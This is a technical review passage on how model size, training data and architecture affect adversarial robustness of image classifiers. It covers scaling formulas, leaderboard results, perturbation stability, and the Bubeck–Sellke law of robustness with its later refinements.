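For hypothetical synthetic images of perfect quality, the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Lower-quality images change B and raise E. The exponent α determines how fast the gains from size shrink. Doubling the parameters multiplies the size term by 2^−0.24, or about 0.85. Halving that term takes about 18 times as many parameters.

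A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under the PGD attack:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 125.75 - 74.96 \times L$$

Each 0.01 of loss therefore costs about three quarters of a percentage point. Applying this to the size term gives the accuracy that a network loses by being finite:

| Parameters | Size term A/N^α | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 0.158 | 11.8 points |
| 53 million | 0.094 | 7.0 points |
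| 316 million | 0.061 | 4.6 points |
| 3.16 billion (extrapolated) | 0.035 | 2.6 points |

The largest network is more than 50 times the size of the smallest and scores about seven points higher. Another tenfold increase in size would add about two points. With the same training data, even an infinitely large network would score only 4.6 points higher than the one with 316 million parameters.

Adding data helps more. According to the formula, increasing the data from 5 million to 100 million images adds about eight points if the images are as good as the best generator's, and more than ten if they are perfect.

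Because the formula adds the two terms, it implies that extra parameters help by the same amount however much data there is. In the experiments, however, small networks did worse on large, high-quality datasets than the formula predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues left those runs out of the main fit, though including them changed the fitted values little. Even so, the formula probably understates what a small network gains from growing when data is plentiful.

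### When a smaller network is better

A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger network and more images. The cost of adversarial training in this set-up is roughly

$$\text{operations} \approx 7822 \times N \times D$$

where an operation is one addition or multiplication. The usual estimate for training a language model is 6 × N × D, with D counting tokens (pieces of words) instead of pictures. The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the best policy is to increase N and D at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, one would use about 3 times the parameters and 3.3 times the images. Poor synthetic images shift the balance towards parameters, since adding more of them helps less.

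By this standard, the earlier record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation spent on it. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, on more images, and it reached 71.59%. The best result published before theirs was closer, at 71.07%, from a redesigned WRN-70-16.

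They then used a larger budget to train a WRN-94-16, with 366 million parameters, on 500 million images, some of them repeats. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. This network is slightly larger than any used to fit the formula, but the formula gives almost the same robust accuracy, about 74%, for data as good as the best synthetic images.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. The smaller network then needs less computation each time someone uses it.

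### The plateau near 90%

If model size N and the amount of data D both grow without limit, only the term E remains. With E = 0.48, the conversion to accuracy gives 125.75 − 74.96 × 0.48, or 89.8%, which is the most this kind of training could reach by increasing size or data.

Progress towards the plateau is extremely slow. Even when N and D grow in the best proportion, ten times the computation removes only about a quarter of the loss above E. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the 73.71% network, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

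The level of the plateau is less certain than the finding that accuracy approaches it slowly. A second version of the formula, which treats image quality differently, gives E = 0.52 and a plateau of 86.8%. Both figures assume perfect synthetic images. At an FID of 1.76, close to the best that Bartoldson and colleagues had, E is about 0.56 and the plateau about 84%. The plateau estimates also depend on extending the line that converts loss into accuracy far beyond the networks used to fit it.

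More importantly, every network in the fit was a WideResNet trained by one method on one dataset, so the predicted plateau is for that setup. A better training algorithm or a different architecture could give different values of A, α and E, and Bartoldson and colleagues identify both as ways to make further progress.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

They also studied how people label attacked images, to check whether the plateau might come from the test itself. One attacked picture of a horse, for instance, looked like a dog to people as well.

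AutoAttack made the best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each of these images and marked their confidence as low or high. They later did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images. The study counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the correct label, or if one person gave the correct label with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of them, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. The rest showed no clear object.

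The three people were on average 25 points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that the three would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, and estimated average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. That is very close to the predicted plateau, and they take the agreement as support for both numbers.

The agreement is suggestive but weak evidence, because the plateau moves by three points depending on which version of the formula is used. Only a few people took part, they knew the project, and nobody checked the 7,371 images. The "one in ten" figure is the human error rate, but the images judged invalid make up only 7.3% of the test set. The attack also targeted a single network, and attacks on another would produce different images.

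Invalid images limit how much extra capacity can help. The geometric argument relies on the assumption that every image in the ball around a horse still looks like a horse. If some of those images look like dogs, a network that agrees with people about them will fail the test, however large it is. A network could still score perfectly and meet the definition of robustness by calling the dog-like images horses, but those labels would be wrong by any sensible standard.

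Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid images out of the test, which would raise their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Since they looked for invalid images only among those the network got wrong, removing them could only raise the score. A fair comparison between networks would need to apply the same check to each network's attacked images, including those it classified correctly.

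### A more pessimistic estimate

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, came to a similar conclusion from a smaller range of data. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with between 36 million and 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss function, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the network got a million synthetic images. They then divided the range of computation into 19 intervals, took the network with the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

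$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives a slightly larger gain of about 2.4 points for ten times the computation, starting from their best network.

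Differences in data probably explain much of the gap. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic images, so their extra computation went into larger networks, longer training and more attack steps. In the other study, the number of images grew along with the network. Debenedetti and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Without synthetic images, robust accuracy depended heavily on the loss function and on whether they averaged the network's weights during training. With synthetic images, those choices mattered less and network size mattered more.

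Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier work. Their best network reached 60.14%. A WRN-70-16 trained with a published recipe reached 59.92%, although the original paper reported 63.58%. That 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation, so small differences between two laboratories' set-ups can easily hide an effect of size. They trained each configuration only once because a single run of their largest network took more than 16 days on four graphics processors.

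### The leaderboards

Outside these two studies, the best evidence on the effect of size comes from networks that one research team trained in several sizes. RobustBench lists three such CIFAR-10 networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), all trained with 100 million synthetic images. For ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, it lists four sizes of ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023).

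| Dataset | Network, smallest first | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-S | 74.10% | 52.42% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 77.00% | 57.70% |

In both groups, robust accuracy rises with each increase in network size, and by more than clean accuracy does. On CIFAR-10, the largest network gains 7.6 points of robust accuracy over the smallest but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. These results fit the idea that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification.

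The gains also shrink among the largest networks. In another set of CIFAR-10 entries, going from WRN-70-16 to the much deeper WRN-106-16 raised robust accuracy only from 64.20% to 64.58%. Extra training data can raise it far more. One team's WRN-70-16 had 57.14% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.87% with it.

Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network is still first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at 73.71%. A modified copy of that network, called MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. But its score fell to 73.10%, below the original's, under an attack that replaced the added component with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. Another of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks, with 79 million parameters, is third, ahead of several with more than three times as many.

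A Swin-L transformer ranks first in Croce and colleagues' published list of ImageNet models, with 59.68% robust accuracy, and the top seven entries all use the "large" version of a Swin or ConvNeXt network. But another Swin-L, trained by a different method, has only 53.82%, less than the smaller ConvNeXt-B. Singh and colleagues found that even minor changes to the design and training had a significant effect. They got much of their improvement by replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutions.

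With a good training recipe, enlarging the network fairly reliably improves robustness somewhat, but size is a poor predictor of robustness when networks are trained with different recipes. Extra width can even reduce a network's stability if the weight on the robustness penalty stays fixed. Robustness also depends on where in the network the parameters are.

The leaderboards may not include the latest work. Their newest entries date from 2024, and RobustBench's code was last updated in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

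*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies what happens when a model uses more computation while answering, without being any larger. The experiments mostly used small vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. Extra computation improved robustness substantially when training had left the model able to follow security instructions even on attacked inputs. Without that ability, better performance on clean inputs did not necessarily carry over to attacked ones. These results suggest that the 10³⁰ operations needn't all go into training a larger network, but they don't change the forecast for CIFAR-10, which is about the size and training data of image classifiers.

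## Why a wider network can be more accurate and less stable

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly and no allowed change alters the label. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measured these two conditions separately and found that extra width can improve one while harming the other. They introduced the term perturbation stability for the share of images whose predicted label no allowed change alters, whether or not that label is correct. If B(x, ε) is the set of allowed versions of an image x, the relation is

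$$\underbrace{\{x : f(x') = y \;\; \forall x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)\}}_{\text{robust}} = \underbrace{\{x : f(x) = y\}}_{\text{correct}} \cap \underbrace{\{x : f(x') = f(x) \;\; \forall x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)\}}_{\text{stable}}$$

In a hypothetical test on ten images, a narrow network labels images 1 to 7 correctly, and its answers are stable on images 1 to 5, 8 and 9. Its clean accuracy and its stability are both 70%, but its robust accuracy is 50%, because only its answers on images 1 to 5 are both correct and stable. Its answers on images 8 and 9 are stable but wrong. A wider network labels images 1 to 9 correctly and is stable on images 1 to 5 and 10. Its clean accuracy is 90%, its stability is 60%, and its robust accuracy is still 50%.

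Stability is of little use without accuracy. The small networks in Mądry and colleagues' experiments that gave every image the same answer were perfectly stable, but they classified only about a tenth of the digits correctly. A network loses this perfect stability as it learns to tell images apart, and in Wu and colleagues' experiments stability kept falling as training continued. They attribute the well-known decline in robust accuracy late in adversarial training mainly to this fall.

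### One penalty weight for every width

Wu and colleagues wrote adversarial training as an ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty for instability:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \max_{x' \in B(x_i,\varepsilon)} \big( L(\theta, x', y_i) - L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \big) \Big]$$

When λ = 1, the ordinary losses cancel, leaving Mądry and colleagues' version. TRADES instead penalizes the difference in predictions.

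They trained WideResNets with 34 layers and widening factors of 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10, using TRADES with six penalty weights from 6 to 21. They trained each combination three times and attacked each resulting model with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The upper half of the table gives the results at weight 6, the value from the original TRADES paper, and the lower half those at the best weight for each width.

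| Width | Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

Going from width 5 to width 10 roughly quadruples the number of parameters, but at weight 6 it seems to gain nothing. Clean accuracy rises by half a point, stability falls by a point, and robust accuracy falls by 0.27 points, which is less than the variation between runs. When each width uses its best weight, the wider network's robust accuracy is 0.82 points higher. Comparing sizes at a single setting therefore partly measures which size the setting suits. This mistake is easy to make because tuning a wide network takes a lot of compute, so researchers often copy the weight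 that worked best on a small one.

The three tuned networks have almost identical stability, about 72%, but differ in clean accuracy. Under TRADES, then, the wider network's advantage is that it can reach a given level of stability while losing less accuracy. In the version that uses the loss difference as its penalty, the best weights for the three widths were 1.25, 1.75 and 2, and stability at those weights fell with width, from 70.34% to 67.31% and 65.71%. Robust accuracy still rose, from 49.24% to 54.36% and 55.78%.

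Some of the fall in stability is a side effect of making fewer mistakes. At weight 6, about 91% of the images that the width-1 network misclassified counted as stable. PGD pushes an image away from its correct label, so an answer that is already wrong usually survives. A more accurate network has fewer of these stable mistakes, which lowers its stability score even if its correct answers are no easier to change. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers that survived the attack:

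| Training | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 6 | 62.7% | 64.5% | 63.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues' version (λ = 1) | 62.1% | 59.3% | 58.5% |

The claim that width harms stability is better supported for Mądry and colleagues' method than for TRADES. With their method, correct answers became less stable as the network got wider, whereas with TRADES, the narrowest network's correct answers were the easiest to change.

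Tuning the weight also helped on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Raising it from 6 to 18 increased the widest network's accuracy under PGD from 30.48% to 32.98%. DenseNets gained only a few tenths of a point. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues used the same weight for two 50-layer residual networks, one twice as wide as the other. The wider one was less stable, but its gain in accuracy was large enough that its robust accuracy was still far higher, at 51.65% compared with 38.34%.

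### Width Adjusted Regularization

Trying six weights on the widest network took 192 hours on a graphics processor. Wu and colleagues' cheaper method, Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), rests on their observation that the best ratio between the ordinary loss and the penalty is about the same at every width, although the best weight isn't. It works as follows:

1. Train a thin network with several penalty weights and pick the best. For a widening factor of 0.5, this was 6.
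2. Record the ratio ζ of the ordinary loss to the penalty at the end of that network's training. Here it was 30.
3. Start training the wide network with a weight of zero.
4. Attack each batch of images and compute the ordinary loss and the penalty.
5. Add 0.1 × (ζ − current ratio) to the weight, but never let it fall below zero.
6. Update the network's parameters using the new weight, and go on to the next batch.

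If the current ratio is 20, the penalty is too large compared with the ordinary loss, and step 5 raises the weight by 1. If the ratio is 35, the weight falls by 0.5.

On the width-10 network, WAR settled at a weight of 16.43 and reached 56.46% robust accuracy, compared with 56.43% for the full search. WAR took 50 hours, including 18 for tuning the thin network. Under AutoAttack, a WRN-34-10 trained this way scored 54.73%, while the original TRADES network of the same size scored 53.08%. Wu and colleagues had also changed the learning-rate schedule to reduce overfitting, so the weight may not explain the whole difference.

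### How steep a network can be

To explain why width might reduce stability, Wu and colleagues turned to the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. It is the smallest number L for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \, \|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Suppose a network gives one score, positive for "dog" and negative for "cat", and has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the l2 norm. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change the score by at most 1, which is too little to change the label of a picture with a score of 1.5 but may be enough for one with a score of 0.4. The local Lipschitz constant covers only the inputs within the budget around one picture, where the score may change much more slowly than elsewhere.

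The constant L matters only relative to the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten makes L ten times larger but changes no label, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness*. A picture is protected when its score is far from zero compared with L.

Wu and colleagues proved a bound on the local constant of the loss for a fully connected network with m neurons in each of H layers:

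$$\|\nabla_x L(f(x'), y)\|_2 = O(\sqrt{mH}) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ within the budget}$$

Quadrupling the width doubles the bound. The proof uses neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks whose weights hardly move from their random starting values during training. It fixes the first and last layers and keeps every other layer's weights within a distance R/√m of where they started. It also needs

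$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{m}} + \varepsilon \le \frac{c}{H^6 (\log m)^3}$$

for a small constant c. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the right-hand side is c divided by about 330 million. No practical perturbation budget comes close to meeting this condition.

A more basic limitation is that the result is an upper bound, so it allows wider networks to be steeper but doesn't show that they are. The evidence that they are comes from Wu and colleagues, who measured the largest gradient of the loss over ten attack steps during TRADES training and found that it was generally larger in wider networks. Since the loss depends on the scale of the scores, part of this increase may reflect more confident predictions.

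### What a smooth fit requires

The best-known theoretical result on size and robustness seems to point the other way. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network has to be large to fit noisy data smoothly. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input and p the number of parameters. The labels lie between −1 and 1, and σ² is the noise level, the average variance in the label that the input can't explain. If a network's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by at least γ, then with high probability

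$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithms. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The network's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The labels contain some noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them.

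Isoperimetry is the least familiar of these. Formally, for every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mathbb{E} f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2 e^{-dt^2 / (2cL^2)}$$

High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this condition with a moderate constant c. With d = 100 and L = c = 1, the chance that the function differs from its mean by 1 or more is at most 2e⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 in 10²².

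The reason for the number nd is easiest to see when every label is a coin flip between −1 and 1 and the network must fit all of them. Leaving out constants, the argument is:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels.
2. By isoperimetry, the function reaches that label on a random input with a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
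3. About half of the n examples have that label, and they are independent, so the function fits them all with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²).
4. If there are N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times that.
5. If each of p parameters has k distinguishable settings, then N = k^p. A fit is likely only if p ln k is at least about nd/L².

A smooth fit, with L around 1, therefore needs on the order of nd parameters, up to the logarithm. With 1,000 examples of 100 values each, a network with 1,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, while one with 100,000 parameters could have a constant of about 1. A score can fall from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.1 if the slope is 10, but the same fall takes a distance of at least 1 if the slope is 1.

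Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit. A network can store every training input and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right sign at each input. The bumps don't overlap if the inputs are far apart, as random points in many dimensions are. With fewer parameters, the network can store a shortened version of each input, but the shortened inputs lie closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper. This construction nearly matches the bound from n to nd parameters. But it only memorises the training set, and its output is zero on any picture far from all the training examples, so a smooth fit can be useless for classifying new pictures.

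### Numbers for real data

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST networks, a comparison they called highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million. But real digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 million and 10 million. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law's estimate is thus roughly right, and much closer than the 60,000 given by the old rule of one parameter per example.

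Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust networks for ImageNet would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, when the largest that anyone had trained robustly had at most about a billion. This estimate is much weaker. It assumes 14 million images, about ten times as many as in the 1,000-class version that researchers normally use, and an effective dimension of a few thousand. Bubeck and Sellke cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. Even with 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, which existing networks already had. They warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. The prediction therefore varies by at least a factor of 100, depending on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure properly.

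The law also differs from the experiments in that it relates training error to the Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm, whereas Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on attacked test images in the l-infinity norm. And it applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the law's conclusion, and that early stopping helps adversarial training in practice. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, does not avoid the conclusion, because the law applies to the small network however it was trained.

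### Why the two results are compatible

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem gives a lower bound on the steepness of any network that fits noisy data, and this bound falls as the network grows. Wu and colleagues give an upper bound on a network's steepness after a particular kind of training, and this bound rises with width. Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the parameters, halves the lower bound and raises the upper bound by about 40%. The two bounds are consistent, although they apply to slightly different quantities: the lower bound to the steepness of the output, and the upper bound to the steepness of the loss. A wider network can represent both smoother and steeper fits than a narrow one, and training determines which it learns.

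Wu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation. At a low penalty weight, a wide network's extra capacity mostly lowered the ordinary loss. At a higher weight, the wide network was both more accurate and more robust than the best narrow network. Mądry and colleagues' capacity argument and the law are both about which functions a network can represent, so a wide network can be less stable without contradicting either.

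### Width, depth and initialisation

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to resolve the apparent contradiction by studying how a network's initial weights affect its robustness. They also use the term "perturbation stability", but for the average change in a network's output, estimated from the gradient, when a *random* perturbation of size at most ε changes the input. A higher value means a less robust network, the opposite of the earlier usage, so "sensitivity" is a clearer name.

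For a network with D layers, m neurons per layer and o outputs, whose weights stay near their starting values, they proved that

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{D^3 m}{o}} \; e^{-m/D^3} + 1$$

This bound applies to the initialisation usual in neural tangent kernel theory. As the width m increases, the square root grows and the exponential shrinks, so the bound rises to a peak at m = D³/2 and then falls. With ten layers and ten outputs, the bound is about 68 at a width of 50, 137 at a width of 500, and 1.05 at a width of 10,000. Experiments on MNIST with fully connected networks from 16 to 16,384 neurons wide showed the same rise and fall.

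Wu and colleagues' bound keeps growing with width, but this doesn't conflict with Zhu and colleagues' bound, because both are upper bounds and the lower one is more informative. They also measure different things. For a network with a single output, Zhu and colleagues' sensitivity is proportional to the average length of the gradient at unaltered images. An attacker can follow the gradient to nearby points where it is longer, and the average can be low even if a minority of images are very fragile. Zhu and colleagues' result weakens the theoretical case that width is harmful, but doesn't show that very wide networks resist attacks.

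Width also helped when the weights moved far from their starting values, which is closer to how useful networks learn. Zhu and colleagues could prove this only for networks with two layers, very small starting weights and the early part of training.

The effect of depth depended on the size of the starting weights. A ReLU unit, the most common kind of neuron, outputs zero for negative inputs and so discards about half of the signal's energy. He initialisation doubles the variance of the weights to make up for this, and the bound on sensitivity then grows with depth. The older LeCun initialisation doesn't compensate, so each extra layer multiplies the bound by about 0.71, and ten more layers reduce it by a factor of 32. Zhu and colleagues count this as a gain in robustness, though one that makes deep networks hard to train. But shrinking all of a network's scores by the same factor changes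 no labels, so lower sensitivity of this kind may not protect any images from attack.

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also doesn't settle whether to put parameters into depth or width. For networks with D layers, their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to favour depth. This advantage nearly disappears if training limits the product of the layers' largest amplification factors, as many methods do. Experiments such as Huang and colleagues' grid search over the depth and width of each part of a network give more practical guidance.

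### Tests on small datasets

In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) tested the law on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. He trained 26 small convolutional networks with about 10,000 to 1 million parameters, using ordinary training, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. The average of clean and robust accuracy rose with the number of parameters. The trend was weaker after he divided each network's results by its clean accuracy. Some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones, and the gains eventually levelled off.

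These results agree with the law but hardly test it. Most of Borji's networks have fewer than the 1 million to 10 million parameters that Bubeck and Sellke estimate for MNIST, so the results can't show whether anything changes at that size. He also didn't measure Lipschitz constants, and his attacks used the l-infinity norm.

Chen, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed because some attacks had failed. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths and again with ordinary training. Wider networks made fewer errors under l2 PGD attacks, and AutoAttack showed the same trend. An automated check for six known ways gradient attacks fail found no problems. This is good evidence against Sun and colleagues' conclusion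 that the apparent benefit of width in ordinarily trained networks is only gradient masking. However, the CIFAR-10 attack budgets were small, at 0.3 or less, and each test used only 1,000 images.

Von Berg and colleagues extended the law itself to classifiers. Instead of the Lipschitz constant, they used the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label:

$$S(f) = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \inf \{ \|x - z\|_2 : f(z) \ne f(x) \} \Big]$$

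Rescaling the scores doesn't affect this distance. They proved, under assumptions like Bubeck and Sellke's, that a classifier with about n parameters that fits noisy labels must have a small average distance, and that a large average distance again takes on the order of nd parameters. They then trained fully connected networks with up to 2,048 neurons per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each got at least 99% of its training images right. The average distance increased with width and then levelled off, as it did in convolutional networks. The fully connected networks got only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images right. The measured distances are also too large wherever the attack missed a closer adversarial example.

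### Refinements of the law

Bubeck and Sellke needed a limit on the size of the weights because a single number of unlimited size can encode a whole list of functions. They built a three-layer network that breaks the law in this way with only one adjustable parameter. For two-layer networks, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that the law holds without this limit. Shmalo (2026) proved this for ReLU networks, apart from a logarithmic factor, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the network's output, and creases in different places can't cancel. If the output's Lipschitz constant is L, the slope can change by at most 2L at a crease, so smoothness itself limits the weights that matter. A network with m neurons that fits n training examples has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m), so a smooth fit takes roughly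 one neuron per training example.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxes the assumption about the data to cover general distributions. One of its bounds, n^(1/d) for n examples in d dimensions, grows with the amount of data but doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger network doesn't lower it. This bound matters only in low dimensions. With 60,000 examples, it is about 3 in ten dimensions and barely above 1 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

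*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies data with more extreme values than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds for these data as long as the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithm, is no more than 61 times the number of examples. Beyond that point, the guarantee weakens and no longer rules out a smooth fit with about n√d parameters. For CIFAR-10's image size and number of examples, n√d is 2.8 million and nd is 154 million. Peter constructed data for which the guarantee really does weaken, though only for extremely large networks, so the figure of nd parameters is less universal than the law's name suggests.

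Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, supply part of the answer. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, mean squared training error R and an attacker with an l2 budget of ρ, then

$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{robust training loss} \ge \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\big)^2$$

If the noise level is 0.25, the training error is 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the loss on attacked training data is at most (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04. The loss on attacked test data is at least 0.25, because no network can predict the noise in new labels. A network that fits noise smoothly is therefore robust on its training examples and noticeably worse on new ones.

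Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit either. Peter cites a 2023 study in which Bombari and colleagues examined two simplified models. In a random-features model, where training adjusts only the last layer, the fit remained sensitive to small changes at every size. Some neural tangent kernel models, however, became robust once they had about nd parameters.

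## Residual and mobile networks under adversarial training

Two networks can have the same number of parameters and very different shapes. WRN-34-10, the usual test network on CIFAR-10, has three stages of five residual blocks each, with two convolutional layers per block. The first stage works on maps of 32 × 32 positions with 160 channels, the second on 16 × 16 with 320 channels, and the third on 8 × 8 with 640. A typical block has 2 × 9 × 160² = 460,800 weights in the first stage, 1.8 million in the second and 7.4 million in the third. Each block needs about the same computation, because from one stage to the next the number of weights quadruples while the number of positions falls to a quarter. The last stage therefore has about three quarters of the network's 46 million parameters but accounts for about a third of its computation.

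Most of the parameters in such a network are in its last stage. If a layout is written as the number of blocks in each stage, with 5-5-5 as the standard, a 9-7-1 network has 17 blocks and a 1-1-3 network has five, but both have about 22 million parameters.

### 125 layouts of one network

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much the number of blocks in each stage affects robustness. They built 125 variants of WRN-34-10, with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of the three stages, and trained them all on CIFAR-10 with Mądry and colleagues' method. They ranked the networks by accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

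Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robustness varied by about 6 points depending on layout. Some of these networks were more robust than some with over 80 million parameters, a size that requires nine blocks in the last stage. The most robust layout, 9-7-1, reached about 54% with half the parameters of the standard 5-5-5 layout, which ranked 45th. The top five layouts each had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

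The winner of 125 trials was probably helped by luck, so changing one stage at a time gives better evidence. Removing blocks from the first or second stage of the 5-5-5 network lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Narrowing the stages had a similar effect. When Huang, Wang and colleagues cut the last stage's widening factor from 10 to 4, robust accuracy rose to 54.99% with only 17 million parameters.

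Narrowing the last stage further, from a widening factor of 4 to 2, lowered robustness, and a network with no last stage scored two points below the standard one. Huang, Wang and colleagues tried all 25 combinations of their five best depth layouts and five best width layouts, and none did better than just narrowing the last stage to 4.

They explain this as a trade-off between capacity and steepness. Trimming the last stage lowered the greatest rate of change that PGD could find in the network's output and raised perturbation stability. Trimming either of the first two stages lowered both stability and clean accuracy. They conjecture that the last stage affects the output's steepness most directly because it is closest to the output, and that the early layers need their capacity to learn the attacked images. The measurements fit this account, but no experiment separated steepness from the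 other things that change when a stage shrinks.

Size still helped once the proportions were fixed, though less and less. The table shows what happened when they scaled the narrowed network up and down:

| Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

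The network with 4.27 million parameters was more robust than the standard WRN-34-10, which has more than ten times as many. Above 17 million parameters, a fourfold increase in size improved robustness by about a third of a point.

The new layout's advantage is smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. Huang, Wang and colleagues compared the largest network in the table, WRN-34-R, with a conventional WRN-34-12 of almost the same parameter count. With Mądry and colleagues' training, WRN-34-R led by 2.3 points under PGD but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack (50.03% against 49.18%). Its AutoAttack lead was 1.6 points with TRADES and 0.6 with 500,000 extra training images. Trimming also helped an older design, VGG-11, which gained 0.8 points after losing more than a third of its parameters.

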